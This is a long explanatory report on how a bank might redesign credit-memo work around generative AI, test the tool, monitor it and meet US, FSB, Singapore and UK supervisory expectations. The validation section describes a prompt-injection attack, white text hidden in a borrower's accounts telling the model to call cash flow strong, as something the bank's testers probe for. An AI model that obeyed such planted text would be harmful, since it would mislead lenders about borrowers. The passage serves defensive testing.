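| Fill in the loan agreement | High | Easy, by comparing it with the approved terms | Ordinary software, from a template |

Where a mistake is expensive and hard to spot, checking a model's work takes about as long as doing the task, so the bank gains little by using one. A model can save time when extracting figures from accounts, because checking each figure against the page is much quicker than reading the accounts and building a table from scratch. A spreadsheet formula gives the right answer every time for arithmetic on checked figures, so the bank has no reason to use a language model for it.

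The entries in the last column should come from tests on the bank's own files. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, skilled people made mistakes by trusting GPT-4 on a task that looked like ones it did well. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, dates the experiment's formal publication to March 2026.

### Handovers and escalation

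When a model writes a whole credit memo at once, a misread figure carries into the ratios and then the narrative. The redesigned process splits the model's work in two. The model first extracts the figures and links each to its source page. The analyst checks them and corrects errors, such as a warehouse sale counted as ordinary income. Software then calculates the ratios, and the model writes the narrative last. The analyst can therefore correct errors before they shape a persuasive narrative about the borrower.

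The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports a similar view from Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for EU banks. She said that people should check AI credit assessments at many points in the process, as well as at the end. Mistakes caught partway through are also easier to correct, because later work doesn't yet depend on them.

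The redesign then lets analysts decide ordinary loans themselves. A loan goes to a senior credit officer if it exceeds a limit set by the independent risk function, if the analyst cannot trace a figure the decision depends on, or if the bank's tests left out that type of business. If one application in five meets any of these conditions, the officers receive 20 a day. If each takes an hour, the bank needs three officers.

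The bank has to write such rules before it starts, because an analyst with a full queue will be reluctant to escalate a case if doing so looks like a failure. It also has to count escalations. If few analysts escalate anything, either the tool is unusually good or they have stopped checking its output.

### New roles and targets

Each memo now takes the analyst about four hours. The analyst spends 80 minutes checking the figures, 40 reading the notes to the accounts and 30 comparing the narrative with its sources. The remaining 90 minutes are for judging whether the borrower can repay, phoning the borrower about anything unclear, and writing down the reasons for the conclusion. The bank therefore needs about 50 analysts for the memos, rather than the 100 it had or the eight the manager estimated. Whether the bank profits from the change depends on what work the other 50 analysts do.

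A daily memo quota would undo all this, since the easiest way to meet it is to skip the checks. The bank could instead measure how long customers wait and how many decisions are upheld when somebody rechecks them against the accounts. The team leaders stop reading every memo before the decision and recheck one in ten afterwards. Each of them rechecks 20 memos a month, which takes about three and a half days at 80 minutes a memo.

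| Step | Before | Owner before | After | Owner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect papers | Chase the customer, 3 days | Relationship manager | Model spots gaps as the customer uploads, 1.5 days | Relationship manager |
| Write the memo | Copy, calculate, write, 1 day | Analyst | Model drafts in two stages and the analyst checks, half a day | Analyst |
| Review | Read every memo, 1.5 days | Team leader | Recheck one in ten after the decision, no wait | Team leader |
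| Decide | Weekly meeting, 2.5 days | Regional committee | At once, or within a day if escalated | Analyst or senior credit officer |
| Prepare agreement | Type and check, 2 days | Operations team | Fill a template and check, 1 day | Operations team |

An ordinary application now takes three days, and an escalated one takes four. Faster drafting accounts for only half a day of the seven that the bank saves on an ordinary loan. Letting analysts decide saves four days and needs no AI. One reason the bank did not make this change years ago is that analysts spent all day copying figures and had no time to take on the decision.

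Barclays, the British bank, describes its savings in a similar way. Its chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, said in October 2026 that modern systems and simpler processes were driving most of the efficiency gains and called AI "the icing on the cake", according to LBC's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs this year* (2026).

### Running the pilot

The bank needs to measure the error rate of its existing process before it introduces the tool. People who copy figures by hand also make mistakes, and few banks know how many. Without that number, the bank can't tell whether the new process is worse than the old one or just makes errors easier to see.

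A fair pilot might use two of the ten regions. In each region, the bank splits the analysts into two groups, one for the old process and one for the new, and assigns each application to a group at random. If managers chose, they would probably send the tidy applications to the new process. Each process handles 600 applications over three months. To count the errors, reviewers have to recheck all 1,200 memos against the accounts, which at 80 minutes each takes three or four people working full time for three months.

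The time saved will be clear within weeks, but errors take longer to measure. Suppose the old process lets a serious error through in two memos out of 100, or about 12 of the pilot's 600 old-style memos. If the new process were twice as bad, it would let through about 24, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in twenty. A three-month pilot is therefore barely long enough to detect a doubling of serious errors. Loans affected by those errors may take a year or more to go bad.

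Before the pilot starts, the head of small-business lending, who owns the process, should write down which results would stop the project. By the end of the pilot, too many people will have staked their reputations on it for anyone to set that threshold honestly. If the results pass, the bank can extend the new process one region at a time, keeping some teams on the old one until the error figures are reliable.

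The published pilots from finance fall short of this. According to the Financial Stability Board, the regional bank's memo tool matched manual review at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud in every test case, but a set of test cases is easier than a month of real applications. A global bank gave its corporate relationship managers an AI platform that drafts client proposals. Their preparation time fell by about half, they held around three times as many client conversations, and the bank planned to extend the platform to about 3,500 managers. The Board gives no error rate for the proposals and mentions no comparison group.

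### Two routes

The Board's case study contrasts large international groups that redesigned processes end to end with firms that added AI to existing processes and kept staff in their current roles. The groups that redesigned wanted "hybrid" professionals who know the business and can build AI tools. They set targets for productivity and cost, and softer ones such as staff capacity.

Some firms fit neither description. One large insurer changed many processes without trying to change them all. It reviewed its manual workflows worldwide to find where AI could have the most immediate effect that the firm could still govern, and it eliminated about 400,000 instances of manual processing in 2025.

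The main reason to redesign the workflow is that nine of the ten days spent on the memo don't involve drafting, so even an instant draft would save at most one day. Redesign also forces a bank to find controls that nobody had written down.

Layering generative AI onto an existing process has advantages that consultants usually understate. It is cheap and reversible, and it keeps controls that staff and supervisors already understand. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, a bank that kept its old process can return to it the same day. A process redesigned around the weaknesses of this year's model may no longer make sense in two years. A faulty redesign also affects 2,000 borrowers a month, whereas a poor email assistant mostly wastes its users' time.

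Layering generative AI onto the existing process seems sensible for email, search and meeting notes, because the person who uses the output can usually judge it. For credit memos, layering is less cautious than it looks. The old process depended on somebody reading the accounts, and the tool removes that reading while leaving every approval step in place. A decent middle option for a bank that cannot face a full redesign is to keep the team leaders and the committee but give analysts time to check each memo properly. Customers would still wait over nine days, but the memos would be sound.

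Adoption surveys cannot show which route works better because they count firms on both routes as AI users. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) argues that such statistics will show widespread use but little measured effect.

### An experiment on 515 startups

The strongest causal evidence on redesign comes from very small companies. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a working paper from the business schools INSEAD and Harvard, followed 515 startups through an online accelerator, a programme that coaches founders and introduces them to investors. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that the researchers randomly assigned 255 firms to a treatment group and 260 to a control group. Every firm received about $25,000 in AI credits and tools and attended three hours of technical training a week.

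The groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. Control firms studied standard entrepreneurship, such as how to find out whether customers want a product. Treated firms studied how other companies had reorganised production around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after. One example was FazeShift, a startup that collects money owed to its clients. Clerks normally do this in eight steps, moving data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift's AI does all eight steps, and people handle only the cases it flags.

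In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, treated firms found 44% more uses for AI than control firms did, mostly in product development and strategy. Nielsen puts the averages at 8.8 and 6.1. Treated firms also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside capital, and their demand for labour did not change.

The obstacle, which the researchers call the "mapping problem", is finding where AI creates value in a firm's production. Both groups had the same tools and technical training, so neither access nor prompting skill can explain the difference. This may be the paper's most useful result for a bank that has spent its whole AI budget on licences and prompting courses.

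The average revenue gain overstates what the typical treated startup gained. Gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a minority of successful firms account for much of the average. Young firms also start from very little revenue. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one that went from zero to $40,000 in revenue during the programme.

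The three main outcomes in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, the trial's registered plan (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), were the number of AI uses, an index of milestones such as having a product and customers, and survival six months after the programme. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The trial paper appeared in March 2026, before six months had passed. At registration, 585 firms had enrolled, 70 more than the final sample. If some of the 70 left after the random draw, and weak firms were more likely to leave one group than the other, the comparison between the groups would be less reliable.

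The researchers also estimated that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26%. That estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses. But founders who spend weeks studying successful AI companies may also change their product or prices, or become more ambitious, so the 26% estimate is less reliable than the comparison between the two groups.

### What carries over to a bank

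Nielsen reports that the median team in the experiment had four people, and a team that small can agree on a new process quickly. In the memo example, letting analysts decide means changing the lending policy, persuading the risk function, altering several computer systems and negotiating with staff. Showing founders new ways of working in the workshops led them to change, but the people from a large bank who attend such a workshop usually lack the authority to abolish a committee.

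The trial also had no planned measure of errors or output quality. A startup can fix a faulty feature the week after releasing it, but a bank that refuses a sound borrower because of a misread figure may never find out. Gains concentrated at the top are also less attractive to a lender. Startup investors can accept many failures if a few firms grow enormously, but a lender can earn at most the interest on a loan and can lose the whole sum.

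One of the redesign moves Nielsen draws from the paper's cases is to have people handle only the exceptions, as FazeShift did. That works for matching payments with invoices, because a mismatched payment shows up as a difference. An invented contract renewal in a credit memo produces no such difference, so the tool cannot flag it. The analyst therefore checks every memo, and the bank saves less than FazeShift's clients might.

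For older and larger firms, the closest evidence comes from American factories. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed detailed data for 2017 and 2021 with the US Census Bureau and found a J-curve: AI reduced productivity and profitability at first and increased them later. Older businesses had most of the losses, and a growth-oriented strategy reduced them. The data predate generative AI, and the initial losses could be smaller in banking because factories that adopted AI also bought robots, which a bank does not need. However, most large banks are old, and a bank that judges its redesign after two quarters may well be measuring results at their lowest point.

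The later gains may come from knowledge that builds up inside the firm. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) traced AI's productivity gains to "organization capital", the durable know-how that a firm acquires by doing the work. They measured it from workers' job descriptions and found that the gains came from jobs that required AI skills and built up this know-how. This fits the memo bank, where knowing which borrowers the tool misreads becomes more valuable each month and can't be bought from a supplier.

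### Cutting jobs before the evidence is in

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said call volumes were rising and the bank was bringing staff in for overtime. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*.

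Even the bank's own figure was weak support for the decision. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work about 1,700 hours a week. Losing 2,000 calls would free that much time only if each call took about 50 minutes of staff time, unless the jobs also included a lot of other work. A bot also tends to take the simplest calls, so the calls left for staff are longer on average. A baseline of hours worked, taken before the bot went live, would have revealed both problems.

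The bank continued in the same direction after the reversal. It announced cuts of around 300 roles in February 2026 and about 120 in April, and the union said automation had affected only six of the 120, according to The Business Times' *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*. In February the bank also launched a A$90 million programme to build its staff's AI skills. The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams* reports that in May the chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that "some work will be done by smaller teams". The union later put the year's job cuts at more than 1,000, while the bank said it had moved over 500 people to other roles, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026).

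Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced that its chatbot was doing the work of hundreds of customer service agents, and its headcount fell from 5,500 to 3,400. Customer satisfaction then dropped sharply and complaints mounted, according to IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned*. Klarna began recruiting human agents again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that relying on the chatbot to cut costs had gone too far, as Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*.

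Klarna still uses AI for routine enquiries and keeps people for complicated ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Klarna reached this ordinary escalation rule through a year of complaints, and could probably have found it sooner by running a pilot with a comparison group.

Bussewitz notes that it is hard to know how common such reversals are. In a survey of about 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% reported rehiring for a role their organisation had cut because of AI, with finance highest at 44%. IBTimes UK has described the 32% both as a share of all the managers and as a share of those who had cut jobs, which would be very different findings. Robert Half also makes money from hiring. The managers' reasons are more informative. Among those whose organisations had rehired, 38% said the work needed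 more human oversight or quality control than expected, and 35% said the productivity gains were smaller than expected.

Outside finance, Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short. IBTimes UK also reported a Gartner survey of executives at 350 large organisations, about 80% of which had reduced headcount as part of their AI work. Deeper cuts were not associated with better financial results. This is only a correlation, and struggling firms may cut more deeply to begin with, but it does not support the idea that the cuts themselves improve results.

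Banks have nonetheless announced large reductions this year. Barclays expects to have cut about 5,000 jobs, around 5% of its staff, by the end of 2026. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that about 60% of these jobs are in support functions, including developers. Barclays could at least point to years of investment in its systems, and Venkatakrishnan credited AI with the smaller part of the gains.

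The role of AI in other banks' plans is less clear. National Australia Bank plans to cut up to 2,500 jobs by mid-2027, at a cost of around A$300 million, and cites "rapid technological change". According to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'*, the union says that executives would not confirm whether AI was the cause, and that about 180 of the roles are moving to Vietnam and India. Standard Chartered wants to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030 as it adopts AI.

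HSBC is considering cutting around 20,000 jobs because it assumes AI will let it shrink its middle and back offices, which control and process what the bank sells. In the memo example, a similar assumption led to a figure of eight analysts for work that needed 50. Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, plans to cut up to 1,500 jobs. Dorrit Brandt, chair of the Danish finance workers' union, told Bloomberg that she could see no correlation between the announcement and what AI can do.

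## Risk management: inventory, risk tiers, testing and monitoring

A bank that halves its team of memo analysts needs to know how often its drafting tool makes mistakes, and it needs that figure from someone other than the manager who wants the savings. Banks have for years managed model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used, by listing their models, testing them independently and monitoring them after launch. They developed these practices for models that return a number, such as a credit score. The practices are poorly suited to a tool that returns pages of prose, but the hypothetical bank's memo tool still has to go through the same stages.

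### Entering the tool in the inventory

The head of small-business lending, who owns the tool, first enters it in the inventory, a central list of the firm's AI uses. Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, describe large international banks that keep their inventories in dedicated software. The software records each use's purpose, scope, risk rating and responsible staff, and tracks approvals and open issues. It also helps show where one model depends on another, so a bank can quickly find the other tools a failing model affects.

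The memo tool's inventory entry would record that the tool extracts figures and drafts narratives for small-business loans, that it can read an applicant's papers but cannot change any bank record, and that an analyst checks every figure. The entry would also name the supplier and the exact model version. It should list what the tool is not for, because staff tend to try useful tools on other work. For example, a colleague in mortgages might hear that the tool is quick and try it on payslips, a use nobody at the bank has tested.

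Each use needs its own entry in the inventory, even when several share a model. A rented model that drafts memos, answers customers and summarises meetings would appear three times, because the consequences of a mistake differ with each use.

### Choosing a risk tier

A risk tier is a class that a firm gives to an AI use to decide how strict the controls on it are. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, offered four illustrative tiers in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners released on 4 November. Following an executive order that September, US agencies use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, so the term includes tools that summarise meetings.

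Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1, the most critical, covers uses that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or money. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the factors that examiners may consider, and the table applies them to the memo tool.

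| Factor | The memo tool | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | The bank lends to a company that cannot repay, or refuses a sound one | Raises it |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct before the decision, hard once the bank has signed or the borrower has gone elsewhere | Raises it |
| Customer and financial impact | 2,000 applications a month | Raises it |
| Autonomy and permissions | Drafts only, and cannot approve a loan or move money | Lowers it |
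| Sensitivity of the data | Accounts, tax returns and bank statements | Raises it |
| Ability to trace outputs | Each figure links to its page, but nobody can trace why the narrative stresses one fact over another | Mixed |
| Provenance | Rented from a supplier that may itself rent the underlying model | Raises it |

Tier 2 seems right for the tool. It handles sensitive data and influences large decisions, which rules out Tier 4, but it cannot act by itself, which rules out Tier 1. The OCC sets no scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier, so another bank could defensibly choose Tier 3.

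The OCC gives examiners the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A manager in a hurry could misuse this example to put the memo tool in a low risk tier, since it is a drafting tool. But an analyst lends money on the strength of the memo, so a poor draft can do more harm than a poor draft of a staff newsletter.

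A tool's risk tier can change even when the technology stays the same. If the bank let the tool approve loans below $20,000 by itself, the same model with the same error rate would move to Tier 1. If analysts stopped checking the figures, the tool would in effect also be Tier 1, although the inventory would still list it as Tier 2.

### Why prose is harder to validate than a score

Validation means independent testing of whether a model does what its owner claims. With a credit score, the validator has a clear target, the number of borrowers who default. If a model predicts that 2% of 5,000 borrowers (100) will default and 160 do, the model is wrong, because chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The validator can also check whether each of the model's inputs makes sense as a predictor of default.

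A credit memo has no outcome of that kind. Two experienced analysts would write different memos about the same borrower, and both could be good. The loan may go bad for reasons no memo could have foreseen. A validator also cannot learn much by looking inside a large language model, especially one that belongs to a supplier.

A language model can also give two different answers to the same question, and a small change in wording may alter what it emphasises. A bank that has tested one prompt therefore knows little about how the tool will behave after someone rewrites the prompt or the supplier makes an unannounced change. The OCC accepts that conventional validation may fall short for such systems, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*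 (2026) points in particular to one-time validation, which becomes outdated when the model, the prompts or a supplier's software changes.

### What the validators test

The bank can get round this by splitting the memo into parts, some of which have right answers. It can run the tool on 300 closed loan files and compare all 12,000 extracted figures with the accounts. A breakdown of accuracy by type is more useful than an overall accuracy of 80%, because a wrong telephone number and a wrong operating income count equally in the average.

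Invented claims are rarer, and the size of the test limits what the bank can conclude about them. If the validators find no invented contract or customer in any of the 300 narratives, a standard statistical rule of thumb lets them be 95% confident that the true rate is below three in 300, or 1%. At 2,000 memos a month, up to 20 could still contain an invented claim. To lower that limit to two memos a month, the bank would need about 3,000 test memos with no invented claims, which few validation teams have time to read.

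To measure sensitivity to wording, the validators run the same file ten times, then change the order of the pages and rephrase the request. They should include requests that reveal the analyst's opinion, since models' answers tend to match the user's views. If the borrower's main risk appears in nine narratives but not the tenth, the bank has found an inconsistency that a single run could not have shown.

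The validators also try attacks on the tool, such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the model will read. A borrower could add white text to a white page of its accounts telling the model to describe the company's cash flow as strong. A person would not see the text, but the model would read it.

Some qualities need judgement, such as whether the narrative gives bad news enough weight. Credit officers can grade a few hundred narratives but not tens of thousands, so firms use a second language model as the grader. Examiners may see this method, which the OCC's framework calls "LLM-as-a-judge" and includes alongside human red-teaming. The grading model also needs testing. If credit officers find 30 misleading narratives among 300 and the model catches only 12 of them, a clean report from it is weak evidence that the narratives are sound. A grader built on the same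 model as the drafting tool may also miss the same things.

### Approval

The validators report to the people who decide on approval, and that group should not include anyone whose budget depends on the launch. Approval usually works best with conditions. The bank might approve the memo tool for two regions and for businesses with simple accounts, decide again after the pilot, and name the person who can switch the tool off.

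Independent testing is worthwhile only if it can stop a project. Freas and colleagues describe a large bank that built a machine-learning trading model, which it expected to outperform its existing non-AI model. In tests, the new model did not consistently do better. Its training data also did not represent live conditions, and its complexity made it harder to evaluate. The bank postponed the launch and kept the old model.

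### Monitoring after launch

In the redesigned workflow, analysts correct the extracted figures before any software uses them, so the bank gets a running error count with almost no extra work. About 4,000 figures go through each working day, and about 800 need correcting. If the supplier changes the model and the error rate rises from 20% to 25%, the daily count rises to about 1,000. That increase is far outside the normal variation, and someone looking at a chart would see it within a day or two.

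Errors that get past the analyst are much harder to track. Team leaders recheck 200 memos a month. If two memos in 100 contain a serious error, they will find about four. A month with eight could mean the error rate has doubled, but chance alone would produce eight or more about one month in twenty, so the bank needs several months of results to be sure. The OCC's framework directs examiners to both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

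A fall in corrections, like a lack of escalations, could mean that the AI is making fewer errors or that analysts have stopped checking its output. Planting a few errors would show whether they are still checking.

Agents need faster controls because they can do harm even when monitoring shows no technical fault. An agent that releases blocked payments, for example, might release the wrong ones. The OCC's framework suggests limits on how many actions an agent can take in a period, automatic cut-offs and a way to shut it down. Automated systems caused rapid losses before agents existed. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour because of a fault in a trading algorithm.

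### Changes and retirement

A firm needs to decide in advance which changes require retesting a tool. For the memo tool, these would include a new model version, an edit to the bank's own prompt and a new type of borrower. The validators rerun the 300 files and compare the two versions figure by figure.

The comparison matters because overall accuracy can hide new errors. Suppose the new version gets 82% of the figures right, against 80% for the old one, an improvement of 240 figures in 12,000. It could have fixed 600 errors and made 360 new ones. If most of the new errors concern one-off income, the new version is worse on the figures that loan decisions depend on. The analysts will also be checking the places where the old version used to fail.

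To catch unannounced changes, the bank can run the same 20 files through the tool every night and compare the results. This costs almost nothing. The results will differ slightly even when nothing has changed, because the model does not always give the same output, so the bank first has to measure this normal variation.

Retirement is the stage that firms are most likely to neglect, because an unused tool seems harmless. The bank has to close the tool's access to customer files, mark its inventory entry as retired and keep the memos, prompts and version records for as long as anyone might dispute a loan. It also has to decide how the work will be done without the tool. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* questions whether the manual alternatives in banks' continuity plans would work at full volume with today's staff and skills. In the redesigned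 bank they would not, because fifty analysts each writing one memo a day by hand can complete 1,000 a month, and 2,000 applications arrive.

### Suppliers and unapproved tools

Few banks build the models they use, so much of this testing involves other companies' products. Freas and colleagues report that banks often lack information about a supplier's training data, its model and how the supplier uses the bank's data, even though the banks are accountable for the results.

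According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require a supplier to give notice before it changes a model, specify who pays when an error harms a customer, and allow the bank to monitor, restrict or end the use of the system. A regional bank may struggle to get such terms from a large technology company, but it can still run its own test files without the supplier's cooperation.

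Many software suppliers build their products on another company's model, so a bank can rely on a firm with which it has no contract and whose name it may not know. Greenberg Traurig notes that the bank is still responsible to its regulator in that case. The inventory entry for the memo tool should therefore name both companies.

Staff can introduce AI without a contract. An analyst who finds the bank's tool clumsy could paste a borrower's accounts into a public chatbot on a phone. The bank would then have sent confidential data to a company it has never assessed, using a tool it has not tested, and would have no log of the exchange. If the chatbot's summary ends up in the memo, neither the team leader nor the auditor will know where it came from.

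Firms that restrict staff to specified tools can easily block websites on work computers, but staff can still use public tools on their phones. A firm can reduce the temptation by offering an approved tool that is about as good as the public ones, and by letting staff report without punishment what they have been using. The reports show which tasks the approved tools do badly.

A routine update can also add AI features to a product without any employee choosing them. A customer database that a bank bought in 2021 may now summarise calls. A check at the time of purchase would miss this, so purchasing teams have to ask existing suppliers about new features each year.

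### What American regulators require

From 2011, American banks followed supervisory guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with guidance numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. It expressly excludes generative AI and agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks that ignore it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more cautious, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone".

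The odd result was that banks had guidance on credit scores, which supervisors have understood for decades, but none on the language models writing memos about the same borrowers. Banks still had to lend soundly and follow consumer law, but American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that the agencies left bankers to settle for themselves many concerns about AI, especially AI agents. In April, the three agencies said they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

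The OCC filled part of the gap in November with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework that applies the model risk guidance to older kinds of AI and concentrates on generative systems and agents. It has six pillars and 16 components. The last column gives examples of questions an examiner might ask about the memo tool.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the memo tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Permitted use | Can anyone run a mortgage application through it? |
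| Risk | Risk classification | What happens to a borrower if the memo is wrong? |
| Control | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Can hidden text in the accounts change the memo? |
| Oversight | Governance, performance monitoring, reporting | Who finds out that the error rate has risen, and how soon? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience | How many memos can the bank write without the tool? |
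| Assurance | Testing, documentation, internal audit, vendor risk management | Must the supplier give notice of a new model? |

The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. It does not cover state-chartered banks, which the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervises. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Many banks have not yet decided where AI belongs among their risk categories. AI rose to fifth place among the industry's top operational risks in the 2026 poll reported in *Op Risk Benchmarking* (2026).

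A sensible bank will prepare for the framework whatever its legal status, because it lists what examiners may look at. The difference from a rule will probably matter when a bank and an examiner disagree, because the examiner cannot just cite a breach of the framework and has to explain how the bank's choice endangers its customers or its finances.

### The Financial Stability Board, Singapore and the UK

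The Financial Stability Board issued the final version of its 12 sound practices on 15 October 2026. They cover many of the same topics for every type of financial firm in every country. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and adapting as the technology changes. Six cover the stages of an individual AI use: assessing risk, selecting a model, governing data, explaining results, testing performance and overseeing the use. The remaining two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers.

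The Financial Stability Board describes the practices as a menu, not an international standard. Large and closely connected firms should do more, and small firms may use only the parts that matter to them. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the Board asks firms to choose a more explainable system where that is appropriate and feasible, or else to consider compensating controls. The memo bank uses a compensating control: it cannot explain the model's prose, but it can link each claim to a source.

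Freas and colleagues, lawyers who advise financial firms, expect the practices to influence supervisors despite having no legal force. That seems plausible, because the Board drew them from what firms and regulators were already doing. But when the June draft appeared, Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) noted that the Board had not designed the practices to address the newest risks from frontier models.

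Singapore helped to shape the FSB's draft. Ho Hern Shin, deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the Board's work on AI, according to the FSB (2026) announcement of the draft. MAS had proposed its own Guidelines on AI Risk Management in November 2025. Under these, firms should keep an inventory and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Reliance is a useful addition to the OCC's factors. The memo tool would score higher on it after the redesign, because the bank could no longer handle its applications without the tool. Guidelines in Singapore are not law, but MAS considers how well a firm observes them when it assesses the firm's risk. The MindForge toolkit, from a consortium of financial firms that MAS convened, offers practical help in applying such principles.

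The UK relies mainly on rules that do not mention AI. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a firm's most senior people need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can act against that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also has model risk principles, in effect since May 2024. They ask banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

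Personal accountability may influence behaviour more than a detailed framework would. An American bank that does not test its memo tool has departed from a document that nobody can enforce, whereas a British executive who approved the same tool may personally have to show what steps they took. The inventory entry and the validators' report are the obvious evidence.

### AI investment and operational losses

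Evidence on whether risk management reduces losses from AI is scarce. The best comes from *AI and Operational Losses* (2025), by Ping McLemore of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond and Atanas Mihov of the University of Kansas. They used confidential data that large American banks report to their supervisors about operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. The data cover 259,408 losses at 36 banking groups from 2010 to 2018.

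The researchers measured each group's investment in AI by the share of its employees whose CVs showed AI skills. Investment one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between groups, was associated with 24% higher quarterly losses. For the median group, with $174 billion in assets, that is about $12 million a quarter. If that group earned 1% a year on its assets, the extra losses would equal a little under 3% of its profit. In the Richmond Fed's summary, *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, Mihov and McLemore express the same finding as a 4% rise in losses from 10% more investment in AI.

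The increase came from fraud by outsiders, disputes over products and treatment of clients, and system failures. The groups with more AI also had more of the rare, very large losses.

A bank that suffers many losses might invest in AI to prevent them, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, the researchers looked at where each group's scientists and engineers had studied as of 2010. Groups with ties to universities strong in AI research found it easier to hire AI specialists when demand rose sharply. Those ties predicted more AI investment, and the predicted investment was associated with higher losses. The method is reasonable but not conclusive, because groups that recruit at such universities may also run more complicated businesses. The result held when the researchers controlled for business mix, earlier losses and region.

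AI investment was linked to a larger rise in losses at groups with weak risk functions. The researchers measured the strength and independence of risk functions with an index that included whether a group had a designated risk officer and how well information about risk reached senior managers. They estimated that losses fell by 9% of the average when AI investment and the index both rose by one standard deviation. This is the weakest part of the paper, because the index covers only 17 of the 36 groups and the researchers had to use the 2013 scores for the following five years.

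When the researchers tracked changes in investment, losses rose about a year later and then faded, much as productivity dipped and recovered in the American factories that adopted AI. They suggest that the early losses come from fitting new systems to old ones and from staff learning to use them. That explanation is a little hard to reconcile with their other finding, that the groups with the most AI lost more throughout the period.

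All of this predates generative AI, and the share of AI specialists is an imperfect measure now that a bank can rent a model without hiring any. More recently, Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Risk‐Taking in Banking*, similarly found that banks were less stable in the year after they increased their use of AI. But McLemore and Mihov point out that other studies have linked AI to fewer bad loans at commercial banks and to steadier earnings at companies in general. AI could plausibly make lending safer while making fraud and system failures more common.

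### Do the controls cost more than they save?

Many bankers complain that these controls slow everything down, and some regulators sympathize. A May 2026 Federal Reserve text, reproduced in InsuranceNewsNet's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), argues that supervisory guidance must not hinder innovation, especially at smaller banks with fewer resources. According to PYMNTS, the Financial Stability Board's final report also counts failing to adopt AI as a risk, since a firm that falls behind may be less able to detect cyber threats.

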